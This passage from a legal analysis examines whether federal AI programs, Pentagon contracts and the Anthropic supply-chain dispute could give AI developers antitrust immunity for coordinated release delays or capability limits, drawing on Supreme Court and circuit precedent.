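Without that grant the claim fails, because only an act of Congress can displace the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court set the limits of executive orders in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), after President Truman ordered the country's steel mills seized to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Truman relied on his constitutional powers, including those of commander in chief. The Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had neither. By the same reasoning, a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by executive order, and Trump did not attempt to do so in his.

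Because the order leaves agencies' existing powers intact, a defendant might argue that the export-control act authorized the request to OpenAI. Officials had used that act against Anthropic two weeks earlier, and OpenAI must have noticed. But the act covers foreign access to technology, while the request to OpenAI also delayed access for most American customers. The government did not cite the act to OpenAI in any public document. Even if OpenAI complied because it feared an export order, threatening to use export powers would not give the government authority over domestic releases.

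### The oil companies and their friends in Washington

The leading case on informal approval arose from a gasoline surplus in the early 1930s. Small refiners in the Midwest and Southwest had nowhere to store their excess gasoline and sold it for whatever they could get, which lowered prices for everyone. The National Industrial Recovery Act, passed in 1933 to help industries recover from the Depression, exempted companies from antitrust law if they followed an approved industry code or an agreement approved under the act. Interior Secretary Harold Ickes, who administered the oil code, authorized an industry committee to work on ending price wars.

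In 1935 each major oil company chose one or more small refiners as its "dancing partners" and began buying the surplus gasoline they could not otherwise sell at a good price. Federal officials knew about the effort, but the companies never got the formal approval that the act required for immunity. The act's code system collapsed that spring, and the companies kept buying into 1936. The Justice Department prosecuted them, and a jury convicted them.

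The Supreme Court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940). It accepted that government employees may have known of the programs and "winked at them or tacitly approved them," but held that this gave the companies no immunity because Congress had specified one way to obtain it. If tacit approval were enough, the Court reasoned, "virtual volunteers" would be making national policy in place of Congress and the officials it had chosen. The Court added that even formal approval would have ended with the statute that authorized it.

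AI companies would try to distinguish *Socony-Vacuum* by arguing that the oil companies ignored an approval procedure Congress had given them, whereas Executive Order 14409 offers developers no procedure for approving joint conduct. The difference is real but does not help much. The oil companies at least had a statute under which officials could have approved their plan, while a developer who relies on the White House review has only informal encouragement. Congress has also created other approval procedures since 1940, including one for voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act, and a judge would ask why the companies had not used it.

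The White House has given a joint slowdown less encouragement than Ickes gave the oil companies. Officials asked one company to delay one model, and Trump rejected calls to regulate the pace of AI. A defendant would be asking the court to infer from that one request that the government approved an agreement among companies.

### Finding a conflict with a secret standard

Even if a defendant found a statute, it would still have to show that antitrust law conflicts with a review whose rules are secret.

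Despite the secrecy, a participating company may have a copy of the framework and could ask to file it under seal, so that only the court and the parties could read it. The government could also submit a sworn statement explaining how a lawsuit would disrupt the review, but it has given little sign that it would help. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. In the records case, the government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information, although an official had earlier described it as unclassified. The government could raise similar objections in an antitrust case. Because a defendant must prove immunity, any gap in the evidence would hurt the defendant more than the plaintiffs.

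The judge would look for terms that address companies' dealings with one another, and none of the reported terms does. They cover how a single developer submits a model and how everyone keeps it secure. They set no line like the one in *Credit Suisse* between permitted and forbidden joint conduct.

A judge could also avoid most conflicts simply by forbidding rivals to agree on release dates while allowing each company to comply with any request from the government. If officials then asked one developer to wait 30 days, it could wait without violating the injunction.

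Antitrust law is also needed more here than in *Credit Suisse*, because the executive order neither requires any official to consider competition nor gives customers a way to complain. Just Security warns that the leading companies could use the review to strengthen their market position, because they help design it and choose who gets early access. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organizations with access in August but found no published criteria for choosing them.

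The table applies the checklist to an agreement closely tied to the review and to the alleged slowdown.

| Question | Agreement to hold models until the review ends | Agreement to improve models more slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Conduct | Rivals promise each other not to release a covered frontier model while officials are reviewing it | Rivals limit how fast their models improve |
| 2. Governing statute | None identified: the review rests on an executive order | None identified: the order does not mention the pace of development either |
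| 3. Regulatory authority | Fails: officials can ask a company to wait, but the order disclaims any power to require clearance | Fails: the order gives officials no role in setting a common pace |
| 4. Active exercise | Partial: officials influenced the release of GPT-5.6, but no public record shows that they reviewed an agreement among rivals | Fails: no public record shows that officials reviewed such an agreement under the order |
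| 5. Core activity | Fails without a statute, although the timing of releases is central to the order | Fails: the order's stated aim is to deploy the best and most secure technology rapidly |
| 6. Conflict | Weak: a court could forbid the agreement and still let each company honor a request | Fails: a company can submit every model for review and still compete on speed |
| 7. Scope of immunity | None | None |

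### Waiting alone and waiting together

OpenAI probably did not need antitrust immunity for holding back GPT-5.6. Protect Democracy alleges that the company negotiated a private agreement with the government, but the government is not OpenAI's competitor. A plaintiff who challenged the delay as a conspiracy among AI companies would have to show that OpenAI also reached an understanding with a rival.

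The same is true if officials approach several developers and each decides separately to comply, since parallel conduct alone does not satisfy *Twombly*. The request would even help the defendants, because it gives each company its own reason to wait. A developer that remembers what happened to Anthropic has reason to take a White House request seriously even if Google has not promised to wait too.

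Companies can violate antitrust law without meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of a Texas theater chain sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices and other restrictions on rival theaters. Each letter named all eight recipients. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court allowed the trial judge to infer a conspiracy because each distributor joined the plan knowing that it required the others' participation.

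A government official could act as the theater manager did. Suppose the official tells four developers that the White House would like a 30-day delay, and that the delay will work only if all four take part. A developer that agrees because it fears the government is still acting alone. But if it agrees on condition that the other three do the same, and the official relays that message among them, a jury might find an agreement among the four. The official's involvement would not make that agreement lawful, just as government involvement did not make the oil companies' agreement lawful.

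If the four developers each honor the White House's 30-day request and then promise one another to wait 60 more days, they could attribute only the first 30 days of the delay to the request. The plaintiffs could seek damages for the other 60.

Developers may still lobby together for longer reviews, because *Noerr* protects joint requests to the government, but that protection does not cover an agreement to act as if the government had already granted the request. A company that receives a government request about a release should therefore get it in writing if it can, and record its own reasons for complying before it learns what its rivals plan to do. The White House has already denied giving OpenAI permission for anything, so these records may be the best evidence that the company was responding to the government and not to a competitor.

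## Checking defense contracts and Pentagon pressure

A frontier company that sells to the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, might claim antitrust immunity based on its contract. Federal appeals courts have occasionally protected companies from antitrust suits over conduct that an agreement with the government required. The company would have a signed contract to show a judge, whereas a developer that delays a model because the White House asked has no binding order.

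### What the Pentagon has bought

In July 2025 the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to CDAO (2025), the companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows," in which AI systems carry out a series of tasks with little supervision. The department could spend up to $800 million in total but did not promise to spend that much.

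The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), noted that defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and that the department had cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. Military users had to accept a usage policy that allowed offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the department used the model.

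OpenAI reached an agreement for classified systems at the end of February 2026 and published excerpts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Under these excerpts, the department may use the models "for all lawful purposes." The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, and the department may not intentionally use them for domestic surveillance of Americans. Under other terms, OpenAI supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own safety filters and provides security-cleared engineers.

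In May the department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, but not Anthropic. The agreements cover both networks for secret data and "Impact Level 7," which Breaking Defense (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

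No published term requires or approves coordination among these suppliers. The terms cover what the department may do with a model, how the supplier secures it and where it runs. The department also said it wanted to prevent "AI vendor lock," meaning dependence on one supplier, and it can do that only if suppliers compete. Federal procurement law requires agency heads to refer bids that show signs of an antitrust violation to the attorney general. Most of the contract text is unpublished, though, so a company's lawyer should check the company's own agreements for a clause that might support immunity.

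OpenAI wrote in March that the department would convene a working group of leaders from frontier AI companies and cloud providers. OpenAI expected the group to be a forum for "ongoing dialogue" on AI capabilities, privacy and national security. The group would let rivals talk, but nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that the department would approve agreements among them.

### The dispute over Claude

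In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Anthropic's Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of defense work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred defense contractors from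 doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

Hegseth signed a formal determination on March 3. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

The department had relied on two procurement statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in California on August 27. The judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it, and that the designation violated one of the statutes, section 3252 of title 10.

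On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 against Anthropic, finding that the department had acted lawfully under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national-security tasks. The decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defense work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

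On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

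### Controlling a supplier is not regulating an industry

A *Buist* defendant could cite this dispute as proof that the federal government controls frontier developers. No CAISI official has ever treated a developer the way the Pentagon treated this company. The Pentagon told it what terms to accept, threatened to commandeer its product and then cut the company off, and an appeals court upheld the exclusion.

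But the department was acting as a customer. It wanted Claude without certain restrictions, and when Anthropic refused, it stopped buying Claude and kept its contractors from using it in defense work. Even the California judge, who ruled against the government on nearly everything else, called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice." Anthropic went on selling Claude to the public and released two new models in June. The 2018 act lets the department protect its own supply chain, but it doesn't let the department decide how quickly Anthropic improves Claude for other customers or what agreements it may make with Google.

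Hegseth's February announcement came closest to regulating an industry when it banned contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. This was the one time the Pentagon tried to use its buying power to control dealings outside its own purchases, and the California judge held that the ban exceeded Hegseth's statutory authority. The D.C. Circuit's later ruling concerned a different statute and exclusion from the department's own supply chain.

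The Pentagon also wanted faster adoption of AI rather than a slowdown. Hegseth pressed suppliers to remove limits, and the department described the May agreements as accelerating its shift to an "AI-first fighting force." If he had carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, he would have ordered Anthropic to supply a model, not withhold one.

A defendant might still hope to benefit from judges' caution about national security. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation and was reluctant to take over "judicial management of how, and through whom," the department obtains AI during a military conflict. If the Pentagon told a court that an antitrust injunction would interrupt military supply, the judge would listen carefully. But the D.C. Circuit deferred to a buyer's choice of supplier. An agreement among suppliers can take that choice away, so the same concern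 could lead a judge to rule against the suppliers.

Defense contracts do not satisfy the regulatory authority item on the checklist for implied immunity. Procurement statutes govern how agencies buy, and no published contract gives the Pentagon power over how fast its suppliers improve their models. A company would have to argue instead that the contract itself required the conduct.

### Contracting officers cannot grant immunity

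Otter Tail Power, the Midwestern utility whose immunity claim failed in 1973, also tried to rely on its government contracts. When several towns it served wanted to set up their own electric systems, Otter Tail refused to sell them wholesale power or to carry other suppliers' power to them over its lines. The Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency that sells hydroelectric power, was willing to supply the town of Elbow Lake, Minnesota, if Otter Tail would carry the electricity. Otter Tail cited contracts, including some with the bureau, that barred the use of its lines to serve towns where it had been the retailer.

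In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court found it irrelevant that a federal agency had signed some of these contracts. It agreed with the government's lawyers that contracting officers "do not have the power to grant immunity from the Sherman Act." Whether such a contract is valid depends on the statutes under which the agency operates. The agency had accepted the restrictions only because Otter Tail insisted on them, and they made the agency's work harder.

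An AI supplier could try the same thing by persuading a Pentagon official to add a clause under which it will not help a rival connect to a classified system, then telling a judge that the government required the refusal. *Otter Tail* directly answers that argument.

### When the government orders the act

Network Solutions ran the internet's master list of address endings, such as .com and .org, under a 1993 agreement with the National Science Foundation. A competitor called Name.Space began selling addresses under about 530 new endings, including .forpresident. Most internet users could not reach those addresses unless Network Solutions added the endings to the master list. Network Solutions did not add them, and Name.Space sued in 1997.

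Network Solutions then asked the foundation for permission to start accepting applications for new endings. The foundation refused and twice told the company not to add any while the government worked out a policy. In 1998 an amendment to the agreement required Network Solutions to get written direction from the Commerce Department before making any change to the list.

A lower court treated Network Solutions as an instrument of the federal government, which the Sherman Act does not reach. On appeal, in *Name.Space, Inc. v. Network Solutions, Inc.* (2000), the Second Circuit thought that went too far because it might shield everything the company did. The court held that "mere status as a government contractor" does not make a company immune. But it found the company's refusal to add new domain-name endings immune, because the refusal was "compelled by the explicit terms" of its agreement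 and by government policy. The court limited the immunity to that one act.

A year earlier, in *Thomas v. Network Solutions, Inc.* (1999), the D.C. Circuit had declined to decide whether the same company was immune. The court noted that a contractor may be able to perform a contract in several ways, "only one of which is anticompetitive." A contractor that chooses the anticompetitive way when it had others is responsible for that choice.

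*Otter Tail* and *name.space* are easier to reconcile if the question is who decided on each restriction, rather than whether a government contract can confer immunity. Otter Tail wanted a restriction and got an agency to sign it, while Network Solutions asked to loosen one and the government refused.

A plaintiff can still challenge reliance on *name.space*. The plaintiff in that case had agreed not to contest the statutory authority behind the 1998 amendment, so the Second Circuit did not have to decide whether Congress had let the agency impose the restriction. That authority is decisive under *Otter Tail*, and plaintiffs in an AI case would be unlikely to concede it.

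As a working rule, a company's lawyer should therefore look for a lawfully imposed contract term that compels the very act the plaintiffs challenge. A term that only permits the act is not enough, and neither is an official's approval.

The Third Circuit applied this kind of immunity to a group of rivals in *Byers v. Intuit* (2010). Tax-software companies had agreed with the Internal Revenue Service to limit their free filing service to taxpayers below an income ceiling. The court held the companies immune from a suit over that limit because the agreement required it. This is the most encouraging precedent for AI companies that want to act together, but they would need a comparable agreement with the government, and none is publicly known.

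### What a California court would make of it

*Buist* is in federal court in California, which is bound by Ninth Circuit decisions but not by those of the Second or Third Circuits. The judge could follow *name.space* if its reasoning seemed persuasive, but *Otter Tail* is a Supreme Court decision and binds every lower court.

There is little Ninth Circuit authority on contractors. The Second Circuit cited *Sakamoto v. Duty Free Shoppers* (9th Cir. 1985), which held that the government of Guam is immune from antitrust law because the federal government has plenary control over it. That immunity depends on Guam's status as a territorial government, which a private AI company with many customers does not have. Name.Space later brought another suit over new address endings in California, against ICANN, the nonprofit that took over the system. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in 2015 because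 the complaint did not state a valid antitrust claim, so the ruling gives little guidance on immunity.

A defendant in *Buist* would therefore be asking the judge to adopt a rule from other circuits and to read *Otter Tail* narrowly. That request is reasonable when a contract plainly requires the conduct, but much harder to justify when the contract does not mention it.

### A contract that orders one supplier to withhold a model

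Suppose the Pentagon pays a company to build a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in military software. The contract forbids the company to release the model to anyone else for 12 months. A customer who wanted the model sues, arguing that the company and the government have restrained trade.

The company has a good defense under *name.space*, because the contract requires exactly what the customer objects to. It would still have to show that procurement law lets the department impose such a term. It should keep the negotiating record, since the case would look more like *Otter Tail* if the company had proposed the exclusivity to protect its other products. The company might not need immunity, because a promise to one customer, with no agreement among rivals, is much easier to defend as reasonable.

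Small changes in the facts would change the result:

| What the company does | What the contract requires | Likely result if the court follows *name.space* |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds the model for 12 months | The same | Immune, if the department had the power to impose the term |
| Withholds the model for 15 months | 12 months | No immunity for the last three months |
| Withholds the model because the contract tells it to "protect sensitive capabilities" | Protection, by whatever means the company chooses | Probably no immunity if the company could have protected them in another way |
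| Also withholds an unrelated model | Nothing about that model | No immunity for the second model |
| Gets a rival to promise to withhold a similar model | Nothing about rivals | No immunity for the agreement with the rival |

The last row is the closest to *Buist*, and there the rival would have no clause of its own to rely on.

### Suppliers who agree to offer the same limits

Suppose that four suppliers, worried by what happened to Anthropic, agree not to sell to the Pentagon without a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They reason that the department can punish one company but cannot manage if all four refuse.

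*name.space* would not help the suppliers, because no contract compels their agreement. The Pentagon's policy is to demand "any lawful use," so the suppliers would be combining to resist that demand. Even if the Pentagon gave in and signed four contracts with the ban, it would only have accepted the result of their agreement, much as the Bureau of Reclamation accepted Otter Tail's terms.

Without immunity, the suppliers would face an unfavorable precedent. In 1983 a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., refused to take new cases for defendants who could not afford a lawyer until the city raised the lawyers' pay. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal per se, although the customer was a government and some of its officials sympathized with the lawyers. The AI suppliers could answer that they wanted safeguards, not money. That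 might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason, but it would not give the suppliers immunity.

The United States would be the most likely plaintiff, since it can sue for treble damages when an antitrust violation injures it as a buyer. Subscribers like those in *Buist* would struggle to show that limits on military use had made their subscriptions worth less.

The conduct in the public record is more innocent than this hypothetical. OpenAI wrote that several other frontier companies generally shared its limits on military use, and that it had asked the department to offer them all the same terms. *Noerr* protects that request, and if each company then decided separately whether to sign, the identical terms would come from the department. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, also filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, and petitioning a court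 has similar protection.

The risk would grow if the companies used the Pentagon's working group to agree on limits they would all insist on. The government's approval would protect suppliers only if they first went through a formal procedure, such as the one for voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act.

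## Putting the programs together and testing four kinds of agreement

None of the federal programs examined so far supports antitrust immunity for a slowdown by itself. A defendant could concede this and still argue that the programs together regulate frontier AI so thoroughly that antitrust law must give way. This would be a claim of pervasive regulation, which succeeded for the dealers' association in *NASD*.

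### The case for adding the programs up

A developer with a powerful new model now deals with federal officials at almost every stage. CAISI tests the model before release, the White House may ask for a delay, and BIS can restrict foreign access afterwards. The Pentagon can shut the developer out of defense work if the two disagree about terms. If the developer misleads customers about safety, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue.

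The offices also work together. CAISI tested Anthropic's new filter before Commerce let Fable return, and it tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI was limiting that model at the White House's request. Commerce Secretary Lutnick, whose department contains both CAISI and BIS, took part in both episodes. Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, cites a Politico report that AI executives who had backed deregulation were calling the administration's crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed. Their complaint would be good evidence for defendants claiming immunity.

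Precedent allows courts to consider some regulatory powers together when deciding whether immunity applies. In *NASD*, the Supreme Court combined the SEC's powers under the Investment Company Act and the Maloney Act of 1938, which had put dealers' associations under SEC supervision. Having several regulators does not by itself defeat a claim of immunity either. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), federal and state officials both oversaw how a telephone company shared its network with rivals. The Court thought that scheme was in some respects a good candidate for implied immunity, but the Telecommunications Act's clause preserving antitrust law ruled immunity out.

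### What the combination lacks

A judge would count only the powers that Congress granted. That excludes the White House review, which rests on an executive order, and CAISI's advice, which companies may ignore. The judge would still count BIS's power over exports and the Pentagon's power over its own supply chain, but neither covers the pace of development.

The programs also have no common statute. Both acts in *NASD* governed the securities market, and in *Trinko* a single act divided the work between federal and state regulators. Congress wrote NIST's AI provision, the export-control act and the procurement laws at different times for different purposes, and never joined them into a scheme for AI. A judge deciding on implied immunity must ask whether antitrust law would keep a statute from working as Congress planned, and Congress had no shared plan for these programs.

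No single agency is responsible for the overall result, and the agencies have different goals. BIS restricts foreign access to some technology, the Pentagon presses suppliers to remove limits, and NIST has instructions to help products reach the market faster. A federal view on how fast AI should improve would be hard to infer from these policies. The president can make the agencies coordinate, and may be doing so by moving CAISI's senior officials to the White House, but coordination would not give them new powers.

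The most serious gap is that no official has the power to review an agreement among AI companies. Under the Shipping Act of 1916, by contrast, shipping lines had to file their rate agreements with a federal agency, which could approve, change or reject them, and antitrust law did not apply to the ones it approved. In *Carnation Co. v. Pacific Westbound Conference* (1966), a company that shipped evaporated milk to the Philippines accused the lines of raising rates under an agreement they had never submitted. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law still applied to unapproved agreements, even in an industry with a regulator responsible for reviewing them.

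AI companies have no comparable place to file an agreement. If a court granted a slowdown immunity anyway, nobody would check its terms, its length or its effect on customers. Combining the four programs cannot solve this, because none of them has power over such agreements.

Regulation can help a defendant a little even when it falls short of immunity. In *Trinko*, the Court was reluctant to create a new antitrust duty for a company that regulators already watched for harm to competition. But Section 1 has covered agreements among rivals since 1890, so the plaintiffs in *Buist* are not asking for a new duty. And none of the AI programs includes monitoring for harm to competition.

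### What the enforcers have said

FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson commented on the companies' request at a Georgetown University event on September 15, three days after Amodei's first essay. He said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that he thought such companies wanted barriers to entry to protect them from challengers. Ferguson said he was giving his personal opinion, did not name Anthropic, and noted that President Trump would set federal AI policy.

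His objection applies with some force to the combined-regulation argument. A company that lobbied for federal oversight and then used it as an antitrust defense would get the pairing he distrusts, regulation and an antitrust exemption, without Congress ever having voted on the exemption.

In October the administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging," according to Law360. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects an established company from new competitors. Among outside critics, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

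These remarks were about an exemption the companies wanted, not about immunity they might already have. An official can oppose a new exemption without holding any view on existing immunity. Still, an official who believed existing programs already protected a joint slowdown would probably have said so when the companies asked for protection.

### Why their opposition is not decisive

The defendants in the SEC cases won immunity despite opposition from the Justice Department's antitrust lawyers, but the SEC supported them. AI defendants lack such support, since nobody at CAISI, BIS or the White House is publicly known to have said that antitrust suits interfere with their programs.

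Such a statement may be hard to get. The SEC, an independent commission, took its own position in *Gordon*, but Commerce and the White House answer to the president, and the Justice Department normally speaks for the executive branch in court. An official who thought *Buist* endangered a testing program would first have to persuade others in the administration.

The enforcers' views do not settle the legal question, because judges decide what statutes mean. The Supreme Court reinforced this in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), which ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Credit Suisse*, the government's lawyers proposed a compromise that would have sent the case back to the trial court to separate protected from unprotected conduct, but the Court rejected it and dismissed the whole suit.

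A judge can rely on an agency's account of its own work without accepting its reading of the law. If Commerce told a judge that an injunction against a joint testing protocol would stop the department from issuing export licenses, that would be evidence of a conflict, and the judge could credit it over Ferguson's objection. The judge would still have to find that the export-control act gave Commerce the power to demand the protocol.

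### The FTC's consumer-protection investigation

The FTC's current investigation of AI companies is another federal program the defendants could cite. The agency confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The subpoenas were part of an investigation, begun in the summer, into possible consumer-protection violations, and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

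FTC enforcement looks better for the defense than CAISI's testing does on two of the four factors. Through Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, Congress gave the agency power to forbid unfair or deceptive practices, and the agency is using that power. If the FTC won a case against a developer, it might get an order governing how the developer tests its models or describes their safety.

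But the power concerns how each company treats its customers. The FTC cannot use a consumer-protection case to approve an agreement among rivals, and under Section 5, no FTC order relieves anyone of antitrust liability. The same section forbids unfair methods of competition. Congress therefore gave the FTC both consumer protection and competition enforcement, and did not expect one to override the other.

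The companies can avoid both FTC penalties for releasing unsafe models and subscriber lawsuits for slowing down by acting separately, though they might complain that they have to risk one or the other. If an FTC order required Anthropic to test every model for 60 days, Anthropic could comply without asking OpenAI to do the same.

### Four agreements compared

Whether the combined programs support a claim of immunity depends on the agreement. The table covers four agreements, ordered from closest to existing federal work to furthest.

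| | Sharing software flaws | Common test protocol | Delays after separate requests | Capability limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest program | GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse | CAISI testing | White House review | White House review |
| Regulatory authority | Fails: participation is voluntary | Fails: CAISI can only advise | Fails: officials can only ask | Fails: no official can set a limit |
| Active exercise | Fails: officials coordinate but do not regulate | Fails: CAISI tests models but does not approve agreements | Partial: officials influenced one release | Fails: no known review of a limit |
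| Conflict | Weak: a 2015 statute already protects much of the sharing | Weak: lawsuits might discourage some testing | Weak: each company can comply alone | Fails: companies can obey every program and compete on speed |
| Core activity | Passes | Passes | Fails without a statute | Fails |
| Missing element | Power to direct what participants do | Power to require or approve the protocol | A statute behind the requests | Any power over the pace of development |
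| Fact that would change the result | A lawful order to withhold information or a model jointly | A valid export license that requires the protocol | A lawful order that covers all the developers | A statute that lets an agency set or approve the limit |

### Sharing software flaws

Suppose four developers find that their models can all exploit the same flaw in a popular web browser. They report it through GOLD EAGLE, the federal clearinghouse, and agree to keep it secret until the browser's maker releases a patch. This is the easiest of the four agreements to defend because the companies are not limiting their own products, and publishing the flaw early would mostly help attackers.

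Implied immunity adds very little here. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, on which the clearinghouse relies, addresses antitrust expressly, so a judge would read the act before considering whether Congress implied any further immunity. The companies do not need implied immunity if the act covers the exchange, and a judge will be reluctant to extend protection beyond the conditions Congress wrote if it does not.

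The companies could easily go too far, though, by also promising not to release any model capable of finding similar flaws until the patch was ready. That promise would restrict AI products, not just information about a browser. The order that created the clearinghouse does not let officials tell participants which models to release. If a statute gave an official this power, and the official used it to issue an order to all four companies, the result would change while that order lasted.

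### A common test protocol

The combined-regulation argument is strongest when rivals agree to run the same safety tests. Within the Commerce Department, CAISI has the technical expertise but cannot compel anyone, while BIS can refuse an export license but depends on others for much of the testing. If BIS licensed foreign access to a model only when its developer followed a joint protocol written by CAISI, the two programs together would enforce common safety tests, which neither does now.

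Fable's return came fairly close to this arrangement, since CAISI tested the filter and Commerce then lifted its controls. But the filter belonged to Anthropic alone. The companies would need a license condition that required rivals to cooperate, and a court would have to agree that the export-control act permits such a condition.

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, also wants laboratories to check each other's safety claims. This is more ambitious than a shared set of tests. It could make the claims more believable, but it would also let companies judge their rivals' products, which has gone badly before.

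The engineering society in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) published a boiler safety code that federal regulations and 46 states had adopted at least in part. An executive of the leading maker of one safety device helped run a committee that interpreted the code. He arranged for the society to issue a letter suggesting that a smaller rival's device was unsafe, and his company's salespeople showed the letter to customers. The Supreme Court upheld the society's antitrust liability. Governments had made the code more powerful by adopting it, but that did not protect the people who misused it.

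An antitrust expert quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) had this sort of history in mind when opposing a general exemption and warned of "anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications." A protocol would be easier to defend if an independent tester ran it, or if it left each company free to decide what to do with its results.

### Delays after separate requests

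Suppose White House officials ask Company A on March 1 to hold its new model for 30 days, until March 31. On March 11 they separately ask Company B to wait 10 days, until March 21. Both companies then release their models on March 31.

Company A delayed its launch for as long as officials had asked. Company B waited 10 days longer than officials had asked, and a plaintiff would want to know why. Perhaps B found a bug, or preferred not to launch before A did. Either reason is lawful if B made the decision alone. But if B had agreed with A that neither would launch first, the officials' request would not explain the last 10 days.

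Adding the export controls to the White House review strengthens the factual case, because fear of another letter like the one Anthropic received gives each company its own reason to comply. It does not help the claim of immunity, because BIS's power over foreign access does not cover domestic releases.

The result would be different if Congress authorized officials to order a joint delay and those officials ordered both companies to wait until March 31. Company B would then be obeying the law for all 20 days. Any further delay the two companies added themselves would still be unprotected.

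### A capability limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's November proposal is much closer to what the *Buist* plaintiffs object to. On November 22, Pachocki called for common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they better understood their models and had better tools to monitor them. Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

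The suggested measure is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. As a model reads a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. The model's loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here N is the number of pieces and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to piece i. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that gave each correct piece a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

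According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's published scores are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and below 0.8 for the latest models. Perplexity as defined above cannot go below 1, so these figures are probably losses on some scale. A lawyer drafting an agreement would have to specify the formula and the test passages, because otherwise two companies could report different numbers for the same model.

Suppose the four *Buist* defendants agree not to train any model that scores below 0.75 on a fixed set of texts until an independent panel finds that people can still monitor such models. The 0.75 figure is invented, since Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be. They also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

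The White House review is the federal program most similar to the agreement because it also uses a capability threshold. But the NSA's threshold covers only cyber capabilities and determines which models qualify for a short voluntary review. Developers may cross it as often as they like. No federal official has the power to choose the 0.75 figure, approve the panel or decide when the limit should end, so the immunity claim fails before the judge reaches the question of conflict.

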